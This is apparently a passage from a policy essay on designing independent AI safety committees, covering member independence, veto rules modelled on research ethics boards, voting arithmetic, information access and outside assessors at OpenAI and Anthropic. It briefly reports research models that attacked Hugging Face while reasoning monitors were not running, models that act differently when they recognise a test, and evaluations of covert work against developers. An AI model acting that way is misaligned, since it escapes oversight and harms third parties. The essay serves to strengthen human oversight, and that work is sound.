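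The order excludes executives, employees and anyone whose relationships would, in the nominating committee's opinion, interfere with independent judgment. It sets no dollar limits or look-back periods. Privacy committee members must be able to understand compliance programmes and read privacy policies, and have any other relevant experience the job reasonably requires. The nominating committee decides who meets this modest standard of expertise.

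Shareholders could remove committee members only for cause and with the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding shares, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, held a majority of Facebook's votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not remove a member alone. His votes still determined who was elected to the board. The FTC nevertheless presented the 20-year order as ending his "unfettered control" over privacy decisions.

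The order also protects the people the committee relies on. Facebook cannot remove its privacy compliance officers, or the outside assessor who checks its privacy programme, without a majority vote of the committee. Members meet the assessor every quarter, with managers absent for part of the meeting. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on management's assurances.

These protections are much stronger than those at Boeing, where the board can remove a safety committee member at any time. But the privacy committee's duties are to hear briefings, review risks and oversee the assessor, not to approve or stop products. Staff must review each new product's privacy risks before launch, but they send their quarterly report to the chief executive and the assessor.

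It is hard to say how well the committee has worked, because there seems to be no public account of it changing a decision. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order and proposed stricter terms, which the company opposed. Shareholders had also sued Zuckerberg and other directors over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reported that a Delaware court had approved a settlement, which insurers will pay. That lawsuit is not evidence of how well the committee has worked, because it concerned what directors did before the committee existed, including their decision to accept the $5 billion penalty.

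### Where outsiders help and where they hurt

Independent members also need to understand the company. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested how much this matters, using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and related exchange rules as a natural experiment. Like Kim and Klein's study of the 1999 rule, it compared companies that had to add independent directors with companies that already had enough, in this case between 2000 and 2005.

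They estimated how hard each company was for outsiders to understand by looking at the analysts who forecast its earnings. A company scored as costly to understand if few analysts followed it, if their forecasts differed widely or if the forecasts turned out to be wrong. Tung reported what followed when the percentage of independent directors rose by 10%:

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies easiest to understand | Quarter hardest to understand |
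|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Across all companies, adding independent directors had no significant effect, because the gains and losses cancelled out. This may help explain why studies of audit committees have produced such different findings about independence.

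Tung doubted the measure for two reasons. Managers influence how accurately analysts can forecast by choosing how much to tell them. Directors also see far more information than analysts do, so a board may understand its company well even when analysts don't.

A frontier developer would probably be among the companies that are hardest to understand. Duchin and colleagues measured only financial performance, so their study doesn't show that independent members would make the developer's models more dangerous. It better supports the narrower worry that outsiders who know too little make worse decisions than the insiders they overrule. A poorly informed safety committee might hold back a harmless model and approve a dangerous one.

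### Getting experts without their conflicts

Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A statute that excluded all of them would leave the committee to generalists, who are less able to judge these models.

Cooling-off periods can cover jobs held before or after serving on the committee. The NYSE's three years is long for AI, because someone who left a developer three years ago may never have worked with anything like its present models. One year, combined with a duty to sell all shares, would probably be better. A cooling-off period before former members can join the developer may be even more useful, but none of the three tests includes one. It would have stopped Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from moving directly from Anthropic's trust to an executive job at the company. It would also shrink the pool of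 candidates, though the law could make the developer pay former members while they wait.

Recusal, where a member sits out a decision, suits narrow conflicts of interest. A member whose firm helped build one model's safeguards could skip the vote on that model and take part in the rest. Recusal doesn't work for a member who owns shares in the developer, because every important vote affects their value. It also weakens a small committee. If a five-member committee needs three votes to stop a release and two members recuse themselves, the other three must all agree to stop it.

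Public nomination, which California uses for the Diablo Canyon committee, gives outsiders a chance to point out ties that the candidate or the company did not disclose. It works less well if the officials who choose members want a loyal ally or have promised voters that the developer will bring jobs.

Fixed terms matter most after a member casts an unpopular vote. If terms are short and renewable, whoever controls reappointment can quietly punish that vote by choosing someone else. A single, non-renewable term of perhaps six years removes this pressure and gives members time to learn how the company works. Members may also grow friendly with the company's managers in that time, which is a reason to stagger terms so that new members join regularly.

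Financial ties are the easiest to forbid without losing expertise, because experts who sell their shares keep their knowledge. Lawmakers should therefore be strict about shares, fees and jobs, but fairly relaxed about an educational background shared with people in the industry, which experts can't give up. They could also require only some members to be technical experts, and choose the others for their distance from the industry.

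### The tests applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

The members of OpenAI's SSC in September 2024 were Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano joined two years later. The first four were still directors of the nonprofit in September 2026, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a full list of the committee since 2024. The table applies the SEC's rule and the NYSE's bright-line tests to them and to Anthropic's four trustees.

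| Person | Disclosed facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolter | University professor; not on the company's board | Passes on these facts |
| Christiano | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; not on the company's board | Passes, as he left more than three years ago |
| D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a major OpenAI customer | Depends on what Quora pays |
| Nakasone and Seligman | Sit on both OpenAI boards | Pass on these facts |
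| Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine | Run nonprofits; no Anthropic equity | Pass on these facts |
| Ben Bernanke | Former central banker; no Anthropic equity | Passes on these facts |
| Christopher Stubbs | University professor; no Anthropic equity | Passes on these facts |

D'Angelo is the only one whose disclosed business ties could fail a bright-line test. If Quora had revenue of $100 million, the NYSE's limit would be $2 million a year, and he would be disqualified if Quora paid OpenAI more than that. Neither company seems to publish how much Quora pays. Whatever the amount, Quora's Poe service depends on access to new models, so he has a business reason to want them released.

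Critics of OpenAI worry most about directors who sit on both its boards, but the SEC's Rule 10A-3 exempts this kind of overlap. A committee member may serve on the boards of a company and its affiliate if they receive only ordinary board pay from each and are otherwise independent. A legislature that copied the rule unchanged would therefore allow the overlap.

Christiano easily qualifies as independent, although his years at OpenAI and on Anthropic's trust probably gave him more personal connections in the field than anyone else in the table. A Delaware judge might ask about his former colleagues at both, but excluding him would have deprived the committee of one of its strongest members.

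Not For Private Gain reported no commercial ties for Kolter, Nakasone or Seligman, but they may have ties it did not report. The agreements with the attorneys general let OpenAI's board decide whether a director's outside interests compromise the director's independence. As of September, OpenAI had not said which directors it considered independent, what standard it used or what its conflict of interest policy contained.

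Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so neither the SEC's rule nor an exchange's test applies to them. Anthropic's own ban on equity is stricter than both, but it does not cover gifts. Under the NYSE's rules, a company's donation to a nonprofit that one of its directors runs does not count as a payment, although the company must disclose it above the $1 million or 2% limit. If the director is only a professor at the university that receives the money, the company does not have to disclose the donation. This is close to the situation that troubled Strine in the Oracle case.

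The two bodies also differ in who picks the members. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, but only Shah remains, and trustees choose their own successors. Management's influence over the trust's membership has therefore faded, while Sam Altman still sits on the board that oversees the SSC. A statute could require, at very little cost, a public register of each member's shares, employers, grants and job offers, which would let outsiders check both bodies' independence.

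## Designing a veto: triggers, votes, delays and overrides

Independent members also need a power that management can't get around by arguing or waiting. Committees at American hospitals and universities have had such a power since the 1960s. Under the federal Common Rule, anyone who wants federal support for an experiment on people normally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee of at least five members that often belongs to the researcher's own institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it, according to HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* sets the same rule for research that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

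Under a one-way veto, an AI developer's chief executive could hold back a model that the committee had approved, but could not release one that it had refused. Managers would still have to decide whether to release an approved model, so the committee's approval would not excuse their decision.

### What sends a model to the committee

A statute could make any of four events trigger a review. Public release is the easiest to define and prove, but it comes last. Internal deployment comes earlier, but the law would have to define it, perhaps using OpenAI's definition.

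A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, but management runs the tests, so testing late or lightly also delays the review. The size of a training run is much harder to dispute because it is a count of computing operations. A review triggered by training size would also have covered the research models that attacked Hugging Face. But no finished model would exist at the time of that review, so members could judge only the plan for how staff will contain the model, what they will monitor and when they will stop.

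A law could combine several triggers for review. The committee would approve the plan before a large training run and the model before each kind of deployment, and it would reconsider those approvals if the model was found to have crossed a capability threshold. The Common Rule, the US policy for protecting human research subjects, works a little like this. Review boards re-examine riskier studies at least once a year, and researchers may not change an approved study until the board has reviewed the change. Each board must also decide which projects need someone other than the researchers to verify that nothing important has changed. That last rule would be worth copying, because AI developers often alter a model without renaming it.

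Under the Common Rule, the chair or one experienced member can approve minor changes alone, but only the full board can refuse them. One member of an AI committee could likewise either clear a small update or send it to the others. The law should require that member to compare each update with the last version the full committee saw. Otherwise, a developer could reach a new model through a series of small updates without full committee review.

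### The question and the burden of proof

A review board may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every listed requirement, including that the risks are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits. The burden of proof therefore falls on the researcher, and members cannot approve the study if the evidence leaves them unsure.

If the committee had to prove that a model was dangerous, its veto would be very weak, because members would have to rely on tests that management had chosen. But requiring management to prove a model safe would stop every release, since no set of tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A workable standard between these two would require management to show that its tests would probably have found any severe danger, and that the model's safeguards held up when skilled people attacked them. The committee would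 then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

Under that standard, members could refuse a model because the testing was poor, without claiming the model was dangerous. Review boards already do this. Rowan Chlebowski's 1984 study of a teaching hospital's board, summarised in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, found that the board sometimes deferred a study because its design was unlikely to answer the research question, which made the risks hard to weigh.

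Under the Common Rule, review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A safety committee needs the opposite instruction, because most of the harm from an AI model would come later, from what people did with it or what the model itself did.

### Counting the votes

Under the Common Rule, a study passes only if a majority of the board attends, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present approve it. An abstention therefore counts against approval. Suppose a safety committee followed the same rule and all five members attended, with two voting for release, two voting against and one abstaining. The model could not be released. If the statute instead required a majority to veto, the same votes would allow the release.

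A higher threshold for approval stops more bad projects and more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the trade-off. If each of *n* members independently approves a project with probability *p*, and approval takes at least *k* votes, the project passes with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. The table applies this to an invented five-member committee whose members each approve 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones.

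| Votes needed to approve | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.2% |

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, majority rule is best when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and a project picked at random would break even. Frontier models are unlikely to fit that case. In an example where one proposed model in ten is unsafe, and releasing it does 100 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, requiring four votes out of five gives the best result, slightly ahead of unanimity. Majority rule there would do more harm than good on average.

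Unanimity also gives every member a personal veto, including one who is stubborn or has an undisclosed stake in a rival, and the formula doesn't account for this. In a study of 61 institutions in the 1970s, also summarised by the National Academies, two-thirds of boards required only a majority vote and a quarter required unanimity.

The choice of voting rule may matter less in practice than in theory, because members seldom disagree when they vote. The board that Chlebowski studied was unanimous in 97% of cases. Members may persuade one another or defer to whoever knows most, and they all read the same file. The Common Rule requires minutes to record the number of votes for, against and abstaining, and the reasons for any refusal. A regulator that read such minutes could at least see whether anyone ever dissented.

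### Deadlines and silence

Research ethics committees are slow by the standards of AI companies. British committees aim to give an opinion within 60 days, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026). The NHS R&D Forum's *HRA UPDATE* (2026) reports that reviews of commercially sponsored studies took a record low of 29 days in 2025. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* shows that, in the third quarter of 2026, three-quarters of the university's full-board reviews finished within 41 days and three-quarters of its expedited reviews within 11 days.

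A safety committee could probably work faster, because it would see a handful of models a year and could start reading while staff were still testing. Two or three weeks from receiving a complete file seems reasonable. Britain's 60 days likewise run from a valid application, so a researcher can't use up the committee's time by sending half the papers. Committees can meet such deadlines. The Health Research Authority's *Performance report* records that, for the second year running, every drug trial in England got its final opinion within 60 days.

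The statute must also settle what happens if the deadline passes without a vote. If the model is then approved by default, management gains by submitting 2,000 pages just before a holiday, and nervous members can allow a release without voting for it. If it is refused by default, as effectively happens with review boards, members can block a model indefinitely without giving a reason. The second risk is easier to manage. The hold could continue after the deadline while the committee explained the delay in writing to a regulator, and a court could order the committee to decide. A committee that did vote to refuse should give management written reasons and a chance to respond, as review boards must do for researchers.

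### Four strengths of power

A veto is the strongest power a legislature could give a safety committee. The other powers differ mainly in who can end them.

| Power | What ends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A new vote by the committee | Members may hesitate to use it |
| Fixed delay | The date | Management can wait |
| Conditional hold | Proof that management has met the condition | A model can pass the named test without the problem being fixed |
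| Duty to escalate | A decision by the full board or a regulator | Whoever receives the dispute may side with management or do nothing |

A fixed delay only moves the release date unless somebody else can act during it. Thirty days may be enough for a regulator to open an inquiry or for outside testers to repeat an experiment. A conditional hold, which lasts until the company meets a stated condition, suits most disagreements better because members usually want something specific. The committee, not management, should decide whether the company has met the condition.

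The duty to escalate is the weakest on its own, though Britain's "reject and report" rule for nuclear sites shows it can put pressure on managers where the regulator is strong.

These powers work best together. Two of the five members might be able to impose a 14-day hold to get their questions answered. Release would still need four votes, and the committee could attach conditions to its approval. Members are more likely to raise concerns when they have a milder option than public refusal. Even at OpenAI, the known uses of the committee's power are requests for delay.

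### How often boards refuse

Most review boards rarely reject studies. Chlebowski's hospital board considered 168 new studies in a year and disapproved none. It deferred 13, and researchers revised nine of these and won approval, then dropped the other four. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that a Thai university's committee turned down 2% of clinical studies and 1% of others from 2010 to 2013. The Israeli military's board rejected 19 of 329 proposals over three years, after a preparatory stage had removed 13 with unfixable flaws (*Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*). *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* describes an exception, a board that did not approve 56 of 215 proposals, about a quarter.

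Research ethics boards change studies far more often than they stop them. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research* found that French committees approved only 31% of protocols without asking for modifications in 1994. The University of Virginia tells its researchers that its board aims to help them reach a version it can approve. Researchers who know that a board can refuse have good reason to accept its changes, so a veto may influence studies even when the board doesn't use it.

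The 1970s study found that boards often rewrote the consent forms that patients sign, but the new forms were on average no more readable or complete than the old ones. A safety committee could likewise spend its time rewording a model's documentation without improving it.

A low refusal rate can also mean that a board approves anything. In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, invented a surgical device, a company and a researcher, and sent a proposed study of the device to three commercial review boards. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that one board voted unanimously to reject the study, and that a member called it the riskiest thing they had seen there. An employee of another board called it "junk". The third board, Coast IRB, thought the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously, without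 checking the claim that the FDA had cleared the device. A search of the agency's database would have shown that the claim was false. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection* and other accounts of the hearing, Coast had rejected at most one of 356 studies in five years.

Coast charged for its reviews and advertised their speed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster reviews, points out that institutions may use any board that meets the federal rules and that independent boards compete on speed and service. MM&M's *Waxman hearing probes IRB shopping, GAO sting* reported that members of Congress worried that drug companies were shopping for lenient boards. An AI statute should therefore limit each developer to one committee and forbid the developer from taking a refused model to another.

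Nobody has established what a good refusal rate would be. According to *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, some critics treat high approval rates by committees that review animal experiments as proof of failure, while others answer that no standard exists for judging those rates. In 2023 the GAO found that federal agencies had not worked out how to evaluate whether review boards protect people, partly because they lacked validated measures. Sending flawed cases to the boards, as the GAO has done, is probably more informative than counting refusals. A regulator could likewise give a safety committee a test report containing a serious error.

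### Two checks in a row

A safety committee would review models that management had already decided to release. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied this arrangement, in which a project goes ahead only if two reviewers approve it in turn. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones, than letting either reviewer approve a project alone.

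Suppose, as an invented example, that management passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, while the committee, judging the same models, would pass 95% and 30%. The committee is somewhat worse at spotting danger, as part-time outsiders may well be. If the two make their errors independently, 90.25% of safe models pass both checks (0.95 × 0.95) but only 6% of unsafe ones do (0.20 × 0.30), so even this weaker second check stops 70% of the unsafe models that management passed.

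That result depends on the errors being independent. If the committee misses every unsafe model that management missed, 20% still get through. This could easily happen if members see only management's tests and its summary of them. Experts can also overlook the same danger, as they did with boric acid at Davis-Besse. A committee that makes more mistakes than management, but about different models, is therefore more useful than an excellent one that repeats management's mistakes.

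Management may also become less careful once it knows a committee will check its decisions. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers who must both approve sensibly set a lower bar than reviewers who can each approve alone, because each knows that the other is checking too. If management began to pass two-thirds of unsafe models instead of 20%, and the committee passed 30% of those, the overall rate would return to 20%, even if their errors were independent.

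A veto can delay safe models. In a hypothetical set of 100 safe models and 10 unsafe ones, management alone would release 95 of the safe models and two of the unsafe ones. With an independent committee, the expected numbers fall to 90.25 and 0.6, so the committee wrongly holds nearly five safe models to stop 1.4 unsafe ones. That trade is worthwhile if an unsafe release could kill thousands of people, but not if it would only embarrass the company. If the committee repeats management's errors on unsafe models, it delays just as many safe models without stopping any of the unsafe ones management would release.

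Wrongly refusing safe models causes less delay than reviewing them. If each wrongly held model waits an extra 30 days, the total is about 143 days. But all 95 safe models that management passed must first wait for the committee, which adds 1,330 days at 14 days each. Sah and Stiglitz noted in their 1988 paper that checks in series cause the longest delays, and that projects can lose value while competitors act. Most of the time savings would come from letting the committee work alongside management's testers, though members would still need to reach their own view to remain independent.

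### Who can take the veto away

A veto lasts only as long as the document that contains it. The table lists five such documents under ordinary American company law, each with an example of a governance rule that depends on it.

| Where the rule is written | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority of the board | OpenAI's committee from September 2024 until the 2025 agreements |
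| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board as well | Boeing's requirement for an independent chair |
| Corporate charter | The board and shareholders together, sometimes by a supermajority | Anthropic's share class for its trust |
| Contract | The parties, if they agree | OpenAI's memorandum with California |
| Statute | The legislature, or a court that finds it invalid | The federal audit committee rule |

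If a committee's veto rests on a board resolution, the board could repeal it on the morning of a vote. Bylaws are only slightly safer where the directors can amend them. A charter provision is much harder to remove at a company with many shareholders than at one where the founders hold most of the votes. Delaware law also leaves a company's business under the direction of its board unless the law or the charter provides otherwise, so a committee meant to overrule the full board should have its power written into the charter at least.

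A contract's strength depends on the other party's willingness to enforce it. A future attorney general could agree to weaker terms or decide not to sue.

Statutes last longest, but regulators can loosen the rules made under them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with plants' safety engineering groups. A federal law could also override a state law on AI. The safest arrangement would require the veto in both a statute and the company's charter, and would bar the company from amending that part of the charter without the regulator's consent. If the statute no longer applied, the charter would still bind the company until its shareholders voted to change it.

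### Release over a veto

The Common Rule enforces the veto mainly through federal funding. Federal agencies support a study only if the institution certifies that a board has approved it, and research may not begin before then. Boards also depend on regulators' confidence. After the GAO's test, the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. Coast stopped approving new studies, then closed and began moving about 300 active trials to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

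The fines in present state AI laws are too small to deter a company from releasing a vetoed model. A serious penalty would take the revenue from the release and, as in European law, a share of the company's turnover. It should also apply to the executive who ordered the release, since a company can treat a fine as a business expense. Above all, the committee or a regulator needs to be able to get a court order within hours to take the model down.

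Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, no court order can recall the model. The penalty for doing this unlawfully therefore has to be large enough to deter it, and the committee should have longer to decide on such releases.

The veto should also apply after launch. Under eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, a review board can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or a study causes unexpected serious harm. It must state its reasons and report promptly to the institution and the government. A safety committee with the same power could approve a model in a doubtful case, knowing it could later withdraw approval.

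A committee has a genuine veto only if no one inside the company can overrule it. If the full board could, the veto would amount to a duty to escalate the decision to the board. If the law allows any override, only a public authority should have that power, and it should have to give its reasons in writing.

### Members' liability

Shareholders might sue committee members over a refusal that cost the company billions, and people harmed by a model might sue them for approving it. The law should treat both kinds of lawsuit alike, because members who fear only one kind will vote to avoid it.

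Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Committee members who are not directors may lack that protection. A statute could extend it to every member for votes cast in good faith, and require the company to pay members' legal costs and insure them. The protection should not cover a member who hides a financial interest or votes without looking at the evidence. With insurers paying, as they did for Boeing's and Meta's directors, members are probably deterred less by liability than by the risk to their reputations.

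### Emergency fixes

Some changes are too urgent to wait for a vote. If attackers find a way round a model's safeguards, engineers should be able to block it at once. The Common Rule allows researchers to change an approved study before the board reviews the change if this is necessary "to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject". An AI statute could let staff switch a model off, restrict access or tighten a filter without prior approval, as long as they told the committee within a day.

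The exception should cover only changes that remove a danger. It should not cover the release of a stronger model, even if the developer argues, perhaps correctly, that defenders need it immediately to find flaws in their software before attackers do, because the model would also bring new risks. The committee could instead meet within 48 hours and approve access for a limited group of defenders, leaving the general release for a full review.

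### If rivals release anyway

Developers will object that a veto achieves little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model the following week. The public faces the same danger anyway, and the careful company loses customers and perhaps its influence over the industry.

A statute partly addresses this by giving every large developer in the jurisdiction a committee with the same power, but it cannot make the committees equally strict. The National Academies recount that Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three seriously flawed studies to review boards at major universities. The 22 boards that took part reached different judgments, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Some AI committees would likewise be more lenient than others, and developers abroad might have no committee at all.

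The statute should say how far members may take rivals into account. Under the Common Rule, review boards weigh only the risks that a study adds, not those of treatment that patients would receive anyway. Similarly, a committee could discount a danger that already exists because of a model on sale, provided that management proves the two models are comparable. It should not discount a danger because a rival is expected to create it soon. Every developer can make that prediction about the others, and if each committee accepted it, they would all approve models that they would otherwise have rejected.

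## Information, staff and money

A committee with a veto can still approve a dangerous model if its members read only management's summary, because they will tend to repeat management's mistakes. In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR compared some of Anthropic's conclusions with the evidence behind them and found gaps that someone reading only the summaries could easily have missed.

### Two company reports and the evidence behind them

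In a February report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

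*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public and a private version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

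METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A committee member who had read only the public version would have had little reason to ask whether they had crossed it.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised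 them. Access to unreleased models mattered because, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had barely sped up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. The public cannot check that evidence, but a safety committee could read it in confidence, which is one of the better arguments for having a committee inside the company.

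### Raw results, early notice and access to staff

A statute should give the committee the same access to test results as the staff who run the tests, including results that management left out of its report. The committee should also have access to the incident log. Not For Private Gain noted OpenAI's admission that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. A committee that received only a list of alarms from those monitors would have seen nothing wrong. The log therefore needs to record where monitoring did not run, as well as what it caught.

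Members also need time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version shortly before release is not enough, because a model can do harm during internal use, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

One workable rule would require management to notify the committee 30 days before a large training run and to share results as they arrive. The two or three weeks for the final vote would start only when the committee's own staff confirmed that the file was complete, because management could otherwise start that period while results were still missing.

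Committee members and their staff should be able to question any employee without asking permission or having a manager in the room. Test results seldom show which experiments employees wanted to run but had no time for, or which result worried them most.

### How many hours a part-time member has

No developer seems to publish how much time its committee members spend on each model, so this is a rough estimate from assumed numbers. A member who gives the committee 300 hours a year works about six hours a week. If half of those hours go to incidents, policies and routine meetings, and the company has ten major releases a year, the member has 15 hours for each release. A five-member committee has 75 hours per release in total.

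METR's work at Anthropic covered one question and took about 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. On the same assumptions, even committee members who worked two days a week would have only about 40 hours for each release. That may be enough to weigh a well-prepared argument, but it leaves little time to check whether the argument is missing something.

OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff for overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The restructuring agreements require the company to supply the resources and personnel that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. The committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed, but if that help comes from company employees, they would still depend on management for promotion.

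### What a small staff would do and cost

A technical team could repeat a sample of the company's tests, try to break the safeguards and read the incident log every day. Full-time safety engineers did similar work at American nuclear plants. The committee should hire these people, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them.

The committee also needs its own lawyers. The company's lawyers advise the company, usually on management's instructions, so they could hardly help the committee seek a court order against a release that management wanted. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has separate counsel.

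The committee should be able to commission outside tests when its own team lacks the skill or when members want a second opinion. However, members might not use this power. Anthropic's trust can request an outside review of the company's risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

The table gives a rough yearly budget. Every figure is an assumption, and the first line could easily double because pay for AI researchers varies widely.

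| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Five people at $1 million each, including overheads | $5.0 million |
| Other staff | A lawyer, an investigator and a secretary at $400,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Outside tests | Four at $750,000 each | $3.0 million |
| Computing power | Fixed allowance | $5.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$14.2 million** |

That is about fourteen times the 2023 budget cap of the Diablo Canyon committee, but only about 0.01% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales. It would be nearly 3% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, so a law should let smaller companies have a smaller team or share one.

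The audit committee's right to decide its own funding is a good starting point, but it covers only money. Computing power is scarce at a company racing to train its next model, and managers could approve the safety committee's budget and then tell its staff that no machines were free. The law should reserve a share of computing time for the safety committee. It should also prevent management from cutting the committee's budget after an unpopular vote, and refer disputes about the size of the budget to the regulator.

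### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November, with four organisations working on different questions.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
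| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for the computing power but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

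In this pilot, Transluce can bring disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, directly if necessary, and will give it the complete, unredacted findings. This helps the committee's part-time members, who will get a technical report that management did not write. But OpenAI still approves the people who do the work. A statute could give the committee the power to approve them and let the company object on security grounds.

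Evaluators can tell the public less than they can tell the committee. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

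These terms are still better than those in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. In newer principles set out in September, OpenAI also asks assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication is sensible when attackers could use a flaw, but a committee about to vote should be told of the flaw at once.

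Researchers complained that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so few employees would use this route to report their own manager.

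OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. By early December, Apollo itself was complaining about the limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

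The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots may still produce useful findings, and no law required OpenAI to run them. But OpenAI can also decline to renew them, so the committee can't count on them for information.

Anthropic has gone further with one evaluator, METR. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

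### When employees want to warn the committee

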